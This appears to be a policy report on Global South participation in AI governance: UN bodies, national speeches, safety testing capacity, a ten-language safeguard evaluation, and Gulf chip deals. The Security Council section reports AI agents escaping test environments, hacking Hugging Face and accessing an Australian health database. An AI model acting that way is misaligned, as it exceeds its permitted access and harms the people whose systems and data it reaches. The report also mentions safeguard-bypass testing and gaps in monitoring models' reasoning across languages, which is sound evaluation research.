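The 40 experts come from all five of the UN's regional groups. They include researchers from Burkina Faso, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Senegal, Uganda, India and the Philippines, and two each from the United States and China. At least 155 member states therefore have no national on the panel. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity, so a Nigerian member does not represent the Nigerian government. Some of the African members work at universities in Europe or North America.

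The panel has one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. At its first meeting, on 3 March 2026, its members elected Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize-winning journalist from the Philippines. Arguing for the panel, Ressa said "The world cannot govern what it cannot understand" in a UN News interview republished by allAfrica (2026).

Southern governments can claim some of the credit for both bodies. They supported the idea, and without their votes the Assembly could not have appointed the panel over American opposition. However, European governments also wanted the panel, and the Southern governments' influence was collective, since no single country's support was necessary.

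### Geneva, July 2026

The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first Global Dialogue on 6 and 7 July 2026. The Global Network Initiative's essay *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* described their appointment as an effort to shift influence away from the usual Western countries. El Salvador's Egriselda López said afterwards that many member states were eager "to finally have a say", according to the UN's transcript, *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

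Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to the UN's page *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, although Guterres spoke of 193 nations in his opening speech and Brookings wrote that all 193 members took part. Some of the other 30 members may have lacked the money to attend. In April the Group of 77 (2026) had asked for travel support for developing countries' representatives.

Guterres has also said that 111 countries were new to such discussions. The figure probably counts countries outside the smaller initiatives, and it is close to the 118 that the advisory body found in 2024 to be party to none of the seven texts it examined. It can't count countries that had never been to an international meeting on AI governance, because about 118 countries had taken part in the New Delhi summit five months earlier, which leaves roughly 75 UN members that had not. On this reading, a government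 could have attended a summit, or adopted UNESCO's recommendation in 2021, and still count as new.

Brookings reported that consultations before the meeting drew more than 1,500 written submissions, and that governments were the only group to rank capacity building first. Most other groups put safety first. Estonia's ambassador, Rein Tammsaar, told UN News that developing countries feared they might never catch up, because frontier developers were concentrated in two countries and moving so fast.

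The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) called AI "first and foremost a development issue" for the Global South. It warned of growing dependence on foreign systems, including some trained on developing countries' own data. China's ambassador also spoke about the AI divide, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026).

Delegations differed on whether to mention human rights. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post by three legal scholars, found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement of the Group of 77 and China. Statements from Türkiye, Japan and a group of countries that promotes AI capacity building did not mention human rights either, but those from the EU, Australia and Uruguay did. Uruguay included them in its own statement even though it had also delivered the Group of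 77's. The group's statement probably left them out because it had to suit well over a hundred governments.

The co-chairs nevertheless listed human rights among four areas of "emerging convergence" in their summary, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces in short form:

- AI could do much for development, but countries need capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions decide who can develop and govern AI.
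- Developers and governments must consider human rights, and children's protection in particular, throughout a system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is well placed to bring them together.

The co-chairs wrote this summary, so it doesn't commit anyone. The 2025 resolution had put human rights on the agenda, so a summary of the discussion was bound to include them. The second point is better supported, because it matches what governments had asked for in the consultations and in their speeches. EJIL: Talk! also identified access to the technology as the shared theme most likely to produce commitments. It found very little in the statements about which forum should deal with AI's risks to peace and security.

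Guterres addressed frontier models and asked for common baselines and evaluation methods, according to the UN's transcript, *Setting the Scene*. He did so two months before South Africa's president made a similar proposal to BRICS, which weakens any claim that South Africa was the source of these ideas. Guterres promoted them again in Bridgetown in November.

He was more specific about capacity building. UN News' *Guterres* (2026) reported that more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for a UN-supported network on it. In New Delhi, he had already proposed a $3 billion global fund for AI, to which governments would contribute voluntarily. The fund would equal about 0.6% of the previous year's private investment in AI infrastructure, which he estimated at nearly half a trillion dollars, and would be a twentieth of the size of the fund that African governments announced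 in Kigali.

### What civil society wanted

Campaign groups from the South asked for much more than their governments did. The Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) listed five demands, including public computing power for the whole world and an end to companies' impunity. The groups also wanted to apply to AI the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" from climate agreements, under which every country has duties but those that did most to cause the problem and are most able to act have heavier ones. This would put most of the burden on the United States and China.

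The principle fits frontier risk rather well, because a few countries create most of it. But in climate negotiations, China long used its developing-country status to resist the obligations that rich countries accepted, and it could try the same with AI.

Five coalitions reviewed the meeting in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They complained that women and Indigenous peoples were too little involved, that governments and other participants had few chances to talk to each other, and that people from the Global South needed help with visas. They wanted bans or moratoria on some uses of AI, including systems that meaningfully increase the threat from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and cited the human rights clause in the American-led resolution of 2024 in support. An Assembly resolution can be used this way long after it is adopted, even by people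 arguing against the policy of the government that wrote it.

The Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI* reported a similar demand from an alliance of 41 governments for AI governance based firmly on human rights law. The co-chairs' four points mention human rights in general terms but include no prohibitions.

### Nine governments in September 2026

Speakers mentioned AI in 128 of 194 statements at the General Assembly's annual debate in September, up from five statements four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements from that week, and these nine show how far apart the speakers were.

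| Country | What its representative wanted |
|---|---|
| Türkiye | A UN convention on AI, which was "long overdue" |
| South Africa | An African stake in the rules, and more processing of minerals in Africa |
| Barbados | Rules that every state has had a chance to shape |
| Pakistan | Serious attention to slowing frontier AI, without "a new form of gatekeeping" |
| India | Each nation's right to develop its own models and strategy |
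| DR Congo | Support for the Global Dialogue and a capacity-building fund |
| Bangladesh | Technology transfer, skills and affordable access |
| Nigeria | No surrender of its technological future "to paranoia" |
| Argentina | No pre-emptive regulation, and limited liability for companies that use AI agents |

Türkiye made the clearest request for binding rules by asking for a convention, which is a treaty that binds the states that ratify it. South Africa took a similar but less explicit position. Its UN ambassador, Mxolisi Sizo Nkosi, wanted the Assembly to commit countries to developing a global framework, as Molobela (2026) reported in *SA calls for global guardrails on artificial intelligence at UNGA81*. A framework can be voluntary, and he did not say that this one should be binding. President Cyril Ramaphosa had gone further at the BRICS summit on 13 September, nine days before the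 debate opened, when he asked for mandatory reporting of serious incidents.

Nigeria and Argentina took the other side. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, acknowledged that people could use AI to wage war but stressed what it could do for health, education and farming. Nigeria had signed the Bletchley declaration with its warning of catastrophic harm, so either its view has changed or it never gave that warning much weight. President Javier Milei of Argentina objected to regulation in principle, arguing that it gives some people the power to limit what others create. His offer of limited liability is nearly the opposite of Mia Mottley's demand in Bridgetown that developers pay for the damage their agents cause, and companies could choose where to do business based on that difference.

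Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, spoke at the Security Council, where his country held an elected seat. He took the case for slowing frontier AI seriously but feared that a few countries or companies would use a slowdown to control access. A slowdown that limited only the training of the most powerful new models would meet most of his objection, because countries that are behind would have more time to catch up. One that also restricted chips, published model weights or the sale of existing systems would keep countries roughly in their current order.

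India's external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, avoided saying whether AI development should slow down and defended countries' freedom to make their own choices. His position is compatible with voluntary cooperation but hard to reconcile with a global limit on model capabilities, at least if India hopes to build highly capable models itself.

The countries in this list do not share a single Global South position. Most of the speakers wanted access to the technology or a say in the rules, but they disagreed about whether the rules should restrain developers. All nine countries except Türkiye belong to the Group of 77, which helps explain why the group speaks about development and does not address frontier risk. A few lines from a speech are limited evidence of a government's full policy, but the differences are too large to be explained by that alone.

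### The Security Council and the American objection

Unlike the General Assembly, the Security Council can, when it finds a threat to international peace, adopt decisions that every UN member must carry out. It has 15 members, and China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto a resolution.

On 23 September 2026, France chaired the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control, the Center on International Cooperation reported. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI had already broken out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained access to a government database of health statistics. Australia had been unable to prevent this despite having its own safety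 institute and a seat at every summit.

The best-known speakers came from North America. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reported that Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wanted rapid incident reporting and common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed systems that would let states assess frontier models, and narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The two company heads were asking for more international rules on frontier AI than Nigeria or Argentina wanted. They may also have preferred rules they could help design.

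The White House adviser Michael Kratsios told the Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China took the opposite view. President Donald Trump had that month called the idea that AI might destroy humanity a "HOAX", according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026).

The United States objects to the UN's authority more than to taking part in its work on AI. It led the first resolution in 2024, under President Joe Biden, and let the 2025 resolution pass by consensus under Trump. It also sent an official to Geneva to speak about adoption and economic growth. But it opposed the panel's appointment, which its delegate called an overreach of the UN's mandate.

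The argument behind this is reasonable. A universal body would let governments with no frontier developers write obligations for companies elsewhere, without being harmed themselves if the rules were bad. Some of those governments also censor their own citizens, and the Group of 77's statement doesn't mention human rights, which won't reassure anyone worried about censorship. The counterargument is that people in every country are harmed if the developers make mistakes, as the Australian case suggests. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue has any power to regulate, so the American concern is presumably about what they might become.

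Guterres seemed to accept that the leading countries would have to act first. He told reporters in September that those with the highest capacity should make contact, exchange information and agree on common guardrails. He also warned that isolated pauses that nobody can verify would not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). That same month, the United States and China reached a narrow agreement on AI incidents, separate from the UN's new bodies.

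### What the new bodies can require

| Body | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| General Assembly | Create and fund UN bodies; recommend rules | Bind governments or companies on AI |
| UN scientific panel | Assess existing research for all members | Demand data from a developer or prescribe policy |
| UN Global Dialogue | Bring governments and companies together | Negotiate or adopt rules |
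| Security Council | Bind all UN members | Overrule a permanent member's veto |

The panel relies on existing research, which seriously limits it because developers withhold so much about their best models. Its experts can point out missing information but can't make anyone supply it. The panel still offers a small ministry something new, an assessment that it did not have to pay for and that no company or rival power wrote. The panel has also begun to publish shorter briefs, including one on languages.

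On 24 November, Guterres told the Security Council that governments "must use" the Dialogue and the panel to agree on common baselines for frontier systems, Xinhua reported. Neither body can do that under its present mandate, so governments would have to negotiate the baselines elsewhere or give the Dialogue a new task. The Assembly's majority could vote to give the Dialogue that task over American opposition, as it did with the panel, but the United States, which has the most frontier developers, would already have rejected the resulting recommendations. Waiting for American consent might produce nothing. Southern governments have to choose between these risks, and the September speeches suggest that they would not all choose the same way.

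The Assembly has so far mandated only one more session of the Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The session coincides with a review of the Global Digital Compact, which member states could use to extend the Dialogue, change its mandate or let it end. The co-chairs, who will set much of the agenda and write the summary, will be the ambassadors of South Korea and of Saint Kitts and Nevis, a Commonwealth country of about 50,000 people.

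## Testing, scientific reports and the capacity to check a model

The UN scientific panel only assesses existing research, so a government that can't test a model itself still has to rely on the developer's claims or another government's tests. Developers have a commercial interest in the results, and foreign institutes test for what matters to their own governments. Most developing countries can't yet do enough of their own testing to avoid this dependence.

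Taking part in a test is also different from controlling it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes control over a test's design (what counts as harm, which tasks to set and how to score the answers) from control over its infrastructure (compute, data, money and access to models). In twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025, African researchers often supplied data, languages and tasks while outside institutions kept control of the infrastructure and the overall design. African teams that led the design but depended on others' infrastructure were at most partly independent. The twelve projects were the best documented from over 200 candidate sources, so they may not be typical.

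### What a test needs

In a simple safety test, evaluators write a mix of harmful and innocent requests and send them to the model. People, or another AI model, then mark each answer as acceptable or not, and the result is the percentage of acceptable answers. A small test is cheap, but a government that wants to repeat the test on every new model needs several things that poorer countries lack.

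Checking a model requires access to it. Published weights let outsiders examine a model's internal workings. With a closed model, they can usually only send questions and read the answers, which is not enough for many rigorous tests. Developers decide who gets more access, and researchers who probe a model without permission risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats. A small ministry has little to offer a developer in exchange for better terms.

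Testing a model also requires compute. Adan and colleagues cite a UN estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have adequate computing resources. Cloud companies and developers offer researchers free credits but can withdraw them. Testing in a language such as Hausa can also cost more than testing in English, partly because models split the text into more tokens, the small units that companies charge for. Companies bill in dollars, so the price in local currency rises when that currency falls.

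Staff are scarce too. Testing whether a model helps with cyberattacks requires people who understand cyberattacks, and they can usually earn more elsewhere. According to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*, the UN panel found in its July 2026 report that countries differed widely in their ability to train skilled people, build computing infrastructure and regulate AI. Fewer than a third of developing countries had a national AI strategy.

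Poorer countries are better placed to write test questions in local languages, since the speakers live there, but they often have to start from scratch. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* explains that the languages of low- and middle-income countries are underrepresented online, so there is less text for building models or tests.

Finally, someone has to be able to act on a bad result. Even Britain, which set up the first government institute for testing models, has limited means of doing so. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) notes that Britain created the institute without regulating frontier development, and that the government elected in 2024 had promised to regulate it but had not yet done so. A country with no such law can still refuse to buy a model for its schools or hospitals, which is probably the most realistic use of a test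 for most developing countries.

### A seat on the advisory panel

Governments that can't run their own tests can still learn about other people's from the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the scientific evidence on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. Britain commissioned the report at Bletchley, and Yoshua Bengio chairs it. For the first full edition, in January 2025, 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated a member of its Expert Advisory Panel.

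Nine of those countries were from the Global South: Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda. Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates, China and Singapore also nominated members. As Britain had planned, the panel drew mainly on the Bletchley guest list. Of these governments, only Mexico had not signed the Bletchley Declaration. South Africa, Argentina and Egypt had no seat on the panel.

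The panel's members advise Bengio and give technical comments on drafts. They don't vote, and the independent experts who write the report have full discretion over what it contains. A Kenyan nominee could point out that a chapter had missed the research on African languages but could not insist on a new paragraph. The same limit protects weaker countries, because no large power can strike out a finding it dislikes. By contrast, governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate reports line by line.

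The 2026 edition, published in February, two weeks before the New Delhi summit, is narrower in scope. It omits the 2025 edition's separate chapters on the gap in AI research between countries, market concentration in a few companies, and AI's effects on the environment. It concentrates on frontier risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. It also covers jobs, the ability of societies to withstand shocks, and the uneven use of AI. More than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% does in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

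The report therefore moved in the opposite direction from the summit declarations, which had dropped frontier risk in favour of access. It did not add more on inequality between countries, though the Southern nominees may not have asked for this, since the UN's panel was about to start work with a broader remit.

### The network of institutes

The governments that do test models cooperate in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose *Mission Statement* (2024) dates the launch to a meeting in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

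Nine of the ten members were in the leaders' tier at the Seoul summit. Kenya, the tenth, is the only one from the Global South. Half the members are Commonwealth countries. None is from Latin America or the Middle East, and China is not a member.

The members removed "safety" from the network's name in December 2025, two months before the word disappeared from the summit declarations. The UK government, which became the network's coordinator, said the change reflected "evolving priorities". The United States has stayed in despite its objections to global governance. *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, published by NIST, the American standards agency, credits the agency's own AI centre with founding the network. Washington seems able to accept cooperation through a group that agrees on measurement methods and has no power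 over anyone.

Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, said at the launch that the network would help members share knowledge and avoid "fragmented governance that could hold back innovation", according to KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*. Over the network's three published joint tests, Kenya moved from marking answers to designing tasks. For a 2025 test of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves), Kenyan researchers built new tasks and tools about fraud, phishing and impersonation. They also translated and marked data in Kiswahili and contributed to the cybersecurity analysis. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model in any of the three tests.

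Singapore, by contrast, influences how other governments test models and can repeat the tests at home. It led the network's multilingual test, co-led the test of agents with Britain, and ran models in both. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by Britain's AI Security Institute, describes the network's first best-practice guide, which members completed around a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. Singapore wrote a separate paper on how to test a whole AI system, including the tools and settings around the model.

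India announced its own institute on 30 January 2025, two months after the network's launch, to do research on Indian data and in Indian languages. India was still not a member of the network in July 2026, although the network had arranged to meet at the New Delhi summit. Countries with institutes also fund this work at very different levels. India's national AI programme, approved in March 2024, set aside about 20 crore rupees (roughly $2.5 million) for safe and trusted AI, or about 0.2% of the programme's budget. Britain had started its equivalent of India's institute with £100 million.

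Comparable figures for Kenya are hard to find. The network's founding statement covers "government mandated offices" as well as institutes, so a country can join without a laboratory or many staff. Sengupta calls Kenya's membership "significant symbolic progress" but adds that differences in capacity persist. "Symbolic" is a fair description of Kenya's infrastructure, but it slightly understates the importance of the tasks Kenya wrote for the agents test.

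### A joint test in ten languages

The network's multilingual test is the best-documented example of what its members can do together. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that every member except the United States took part. The participating members tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu.

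The testing started with 699 English prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Some were harmless, to check whether the models refused too often.

| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Translating and checking more than 6,000 prompts | The participating institutes |
| Running both models in all ten languages | Singapore |
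| Repeating the runs under slightly different conditions | Japan in Japanese, Australia in Mandarin |
| Marking the answers with a third AI model | Singapore |
| Marking the answers by hand | Each institute, in one to three languages |
| Writing the marking guide and analysing the results | Singapore, with comments from the others |

The safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, including in Japanese and Mandarin as well as Kiswahili, but results in every language stayed within about 10 to 15% of those in English. More than 80% of one model's answers were acceptable, compared with more than 60% of the other's. The safeguards were weakest against attempts to get around them and strongest in protecting intellectual property. In Kiswahili, Telugu and three other languages, the models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful information anyway. Invented or meaningless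 answers were more common in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili.

These results are only indicative, as Vij and colleagues acknowledge, because most languages had a single run and few markers. With 100 prompts in a category and 80% of the answers acceptable, the usual margin of error is about plus or minus 8 percentage points. A 10-point difference between two languages in one category could therefore be chance, although the same difference across all 699 prompts probably would not be. Both models also date from 2024, so the test is weak evidence about the safeguards of the best models in late 2026.

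The institutes learned from the test that literal translation was not good enough. Some prompts referred to Japanese media figures, and others kept English names in sentences written in another language. The institutes also found that the AI marker was useful as a first check but missed subtle harms, so people still had to read the answers. The network later listed attention to different languages and cultures among its points of consensus, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

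Kenya deserves little credit for that general point, which ministers in Seoul had already accepted and Singapore was promoting. It deserves more for writing the fraud tasks in the later test of agents, since no other member seems likely to have written them.

### Weaker safeguards in less common languages

Other research suggests that the gap is real and affects more than a model's answers. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reviews studies that compared the same content in different languages. In one, models' judgements about what was safe varied sharply between translations into twelve Indian languages. In another, problems were harder to detect from a model's written reasoning in some languages than in others. Developers rely on this monitoring, so they could miss other weaknesses where it works poorly.

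Most of this research covers languages with tens of millions of speakers. The gap may be wider for the thousands of smaller languages, for which hardly anyone has built a test. A weak safeguard in one language makes a model less safe for everyone, because the model's users can be anywhere.

The UN scientific panel addressed the subject in a brief on capacity building, published the day before the Bridgetown summit in November 2026. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary from the UN's innovation network, says that models perform substantially worse in many underrepresented languages and that people can bypass the models' protections more easily in some of those languages. The panel recommended test sets written with native speakers. Two of its members, Joyce Nakatumba-Nabende of Makerere University in Uganda and Vukosi Marivate of an African languages laboratory in South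 Africa, work on closely related problems, according to Canada's IDRC, which funds research in developing countries. They may well have influenced the brief, though their membership doesn't prove it.

The panel said more broadly that a country can benefit from AI without its own frontier model. It can use existing systems, adapt models with published weights, or build small models for a single task. Such small models have already produced documented benefits in health and agriculture. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the panel thought that local data was the best investment because people can reuse it for many purposes, but that it currently received the least money.

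The panel also said that countries could "sidestep many AI risks" this way. They could avoid the risks of depending on a large foreign model, but not attacks that someone elsewhere carries out with one. The panel did call for guardrails on frontier models before and during deployment, which developing countries can't put in place themselves.

### Could richer countries do this without them?

Testing in local languages is the strongest example of work that Southern governments can contribute and richer ones can't easily do alone. Southern officials and researchers speak the languages, know which frauds are common, and can tell when a reply that sounds like a polite refusal actually answers the request. Native speakers noticed failures in both literal translation and AI marking.

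But the joint test partly undermines the claim. It included Telugu and Farsi, although neither India nor Iran was a member. Vij and colleagues say that fluent speakers of all ten languages were available within the institutes. Rich countries have large immigrant communities and can also hire speakers. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* used an AI model to translate 199 harmful prompts into five Indian languages, and software to check the quality. As translation improves, outsiders will be able to do more of this work.

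Other organisations are already working on AI for underrepresented languages. The South Korean institute worked with the UN Development Programme on Song, Cho and colleagues' *Building Safer AI for All Languages* (2026), which looks at how to bring AI to another 1.2 billion people. In September 2026 the Gates Foundation formed a coalition with Anthropic, Google, the OpenAI Foundation and dozens of other organisations to collect data in these languages (ABC News, *Gates Foundation launches coalition for more representative language data sets for AI*, 2026). The Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language* includes a commitment to set benchmarks and make sure that developers use them. The coalition has a direct connection to the companies, which the Kenyan institute lacks, but the companies under test would also help to fund or choose the tests.

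Richer countries can therefore replace some language expertise, but other local contributions are harder to replace. A government knows things that a hired translator doesn't, such as which scams people report to the police or the central bank, and which AI systems its ministries are about to buy. It can also decide, with some legitimacy, what counts as harm under local law. For languages with few speakers abroad, local people may be the only ones who can do the work. Schlaepfer (2026), in *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Should Tackle the AI Language Gap*, pointed out that the Dialogue brings together an unusual number of language communities. None of them would have much bargaining power separately, but together they could offer a collection of tests in a hundred languages that the UK or Singapore would struggle to assemble alone.

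### Is safety testing a good use of scarce money?

Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) argue in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* that safety makes innovation possible, which would give a low-income country a reason to pay for testing foreign AI models even when it can't pay all its nurses. People adopt a technology when they trust it, as Kenyans did with the mobile payment service M-PESA, and investors like predictable rules. Neglecting safety can also be expensive. The Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines cost more than $2 billion and never opened, which the paper attributes to planning that ignored local risks. In 2022 a ransomware attack on more than 20 government bodies in Costa Rica cost the country about 2.4% of its annual GDP.

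Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Wiaterek and colleagues also write that cybercrime cost African countries 10% of their GDP in 2021, or $4.12 billion. The two figures can't both be right, since Africa's economy was worth more than $2 trillion and $4.12 billion is about 0.2% of that. The Costa Rican attack is a good argument for backups and secure networks, which a country needs with or without AI. M-PESA succeeded because the service itself was secure, not because Kenya had a laboratory to test other people's software.

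The argument against testing is strongest for tests that someone else already runs. If Britain publishes a sound evaluation of whether a model helps with biological weapons, Malawi gains almost nothing by repeating it. According to UK AISI's summary, the French institute advises other members of the network to start by asking what decision a test would inform and what result would change that decision. By that standard, a low-income country should rarely test for frontier risks but should check a Chichewa health chatbot before its clinics use it.

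Safety and development also conflict less over language data than over most other spending, because the same recordings, translations and native speakers can help both to build a system and to test it. A few evaluators attached to a university or a procurement office would cost far less than a national institute. Neighbouring countries that share a language could split the cost, much as participants in Bridgetown proposed sharing pools of chips.

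Guterres's proposed $3 billion Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building could pay for some of this. He said in Bridgetown that every country should be able to test whether AI works safely in its own conditions. allAfrica still described the fund as a proposal on 23 November 2026, and no share has been announced for testing. The General Assembly could create the fund by a majority vote, but contributions would be voluntary, so the vote would not guarantee any money.

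## Chips, capital, minerals and competing offers from the United States and China

A country may not need a seat in any forum if it has something that a developer, or a government with power over developers, wants. The Gulf monarchies have cheap energy and very large state investment funds, the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) has cobalt, and India has hundreds of millions of internet users. These countries have mostly used these assets to get chips, investment and security, and rarely to ask for safer AI.

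### What the Gulf has to offer

The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, according to a July 2026 estimate by the UN scientific panel cited by Brookings. All other countries, including Japan and those in Europe and the Gulf, share the remaining 10% or so.

Counts of data centres are less informative because they ignore size. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, cites a directory with more than 4,400 data centres in the United States, 369 in China and about 260 in Africa. By this count, Germany has more data centres than China, although China has far more AI compute.

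American developers need electricity, sites and money. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia can supply all three quickly, because their rulers control the main energy companies and investment funds.

| | United Arab Emirates | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Main AI company | G42, chaired by the national security adviser | Humain, set up by the state's Public Investment Fund |
| Planned data centres | A 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, with 1 gigawatt for OpenAI's Stargate UAE project | About 1.9 gigawatts by 2030 and 6 gigawatts by 2034 |
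| Stakes in frontier developers | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, through the state-backed fund MGX | $3 billion in xAI, through Humain |
| US chip approval, November 2025 | Up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or the equivalent | The same |
| US chip rule, July 2026 | No licence needed for the government and approved companies | Not covered |

The data-centre figures are plans from 2025, not working capacity. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The chips the US government approved in November 2025 would use perhaps a tenth of a gigawatt. The partners in Stargate UAE expected to open its first 200 megawatts in 2026.

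The investments are small compared with the rest of the industry. Cai and Guan, citing Stanford HAI, put private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion in 2025. Humain's stake in xAI, which it bought in early 2026, equals about 1% of that. MGX has invested more widely and was a founding investor in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme in the United States.

### From licences to open access

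The United States began to require licences for advanced AI chips bound for the Gulf in October 2023, because it feared that the chips, or the computing power they provide, would reach China. It then loosened its controls in stages:

- In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under a security agreement that both governments supported. G42 had been selling its Chinese investments and removing equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board.
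- In May 2025, during a visit by President Donald Trump, the Emirates promised to bring their security rules closer to American ones and to stop the diversion of American technology. They also promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the Emirates.
- In November 2025, the US Commerce Department approved chips for G42 and Humain on condition that both met security and reporting requirements.
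- In July 2026, it dropped the licence requirement for the Emirati government and approved companies.

The July rule put the Emirates in "A:5", an American export category for trusted partners. According to Ata in *Major US boost for UAE*, they are the first Arab country in it. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reported for Reuters that G42 and its subsidiary Core42 no longer need licences for AI chips and servers. Neither do Amazon, Apple and xAI for their operations in the country. The rule also covers military equipment and satellites. Hawkins (2026), in *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales*, noted that it covers technology for producing oil and gas too.

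The Commerce Department publicly gave military and commercial reasons. It cited decades of cooperation against Iran and said that the Emirates had "played a key role" during the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026. It also valued Emirati direct investment in the United States at over $1 trillion, Freifeld reported. That figure probably includes promised investment or other kinds of holdings, since American statistics from a few years earlier put direct investment in the tens of billions.

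Critics suspected another motive for the rule. The department promised to "favorably review" chip applications involving the UAE firm MGX, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC story reposted by ChinaTechNews. MGX had paid for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with a digital currency from a company linked to Trump's family. Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted the commerce secretary to testify about the rule and its security risks. In *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) wrote that it was unclear what the United States had received in return.

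### Influence over exports but not over models

This rule is good evidence of Emirati influence. The Emirates had wanted chips for years and had previously needed licences, and Washington would probably not have written the rule without them. Whether the war, the investments or the business ties mattered most, the Emirates were the reason for it. Few developing economies can show such a clear effect on the policy of a government with power over frontier developers.

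But they obtained only access. Washington's public conditions cover who may use the chips and how to keep them from China. They don't require anyone to test a model for dangerous capabilities or to give the Emirati government the results. Emirati companies have made voluntary safety pledges, but there is no public sign that the government made safety a condition of hosting OpenAI or investing in it.

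Security and safety overlap in one respect, because a thief who stole a frontier model's weights could remove its safeguards. If a developer keeps those weights in Abu Dhabi, protecting them well benefits people everywhere. The American security conditions may therefore have made frontier AI slightly safer, although the demand for them came from Washington, not the Gulf.

Gulf funds could, in principle, use their shares in AI developers to make demands, including on safety. No Gulf fund is known to have a seat on the board of OpenAI or Anthropic, whereas Microsoft obtained one at G42. In a memo to staff that WIRED published in July 2025, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, worried that investors who might contribute to future rounds would gain "soft power" over the company. He proposed to take Gulf money only as a financial investment and to refuse further demands. The memo suggests that such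 influence is possible and that at least one developer meant to resist it, although Amodei was more concerned about pressure to build large training clusters in the Gulf than about demands for safety.

Hosting data centres gives the Gulf states a different kind of power, since they can inspect the buildings or cut off their electricity. If a developer came to rely on Abu Dhabi for a large share of its compute, the Emirates could ask for advance warning of new models or a role in testing them. For now, developers have most of their compute elsewhere, and the Emirates would risk losing access to the next generation of chips if they made a serious threat.

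The deals have tied the Emirates to American security policy more than they have given the country a say over frontier AI. The July rule loosened those ties by removing case-by-case approval, but the United States could reverse this by taking the Emirates off its list. Returning to Huawei would also be expensive for G42. Saudi Arabia is in a weaker position because the new rule does not cover it and it has fewer stakes in frontier developers.

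### Qatar, Bahrain, Israel and Türkiye

Qatar, like its neighbours, has offered capital and sought a place in the industry. Its sovereign wealth fund invested in Anthropic in 2025, and in January 2026 the country joined Pax Silica, an American partnership on supply chains. Bahrain has much less money to invest, but it has hosted an Amazon cloud region since 2019 and has signed the Paris Call for AI Security.

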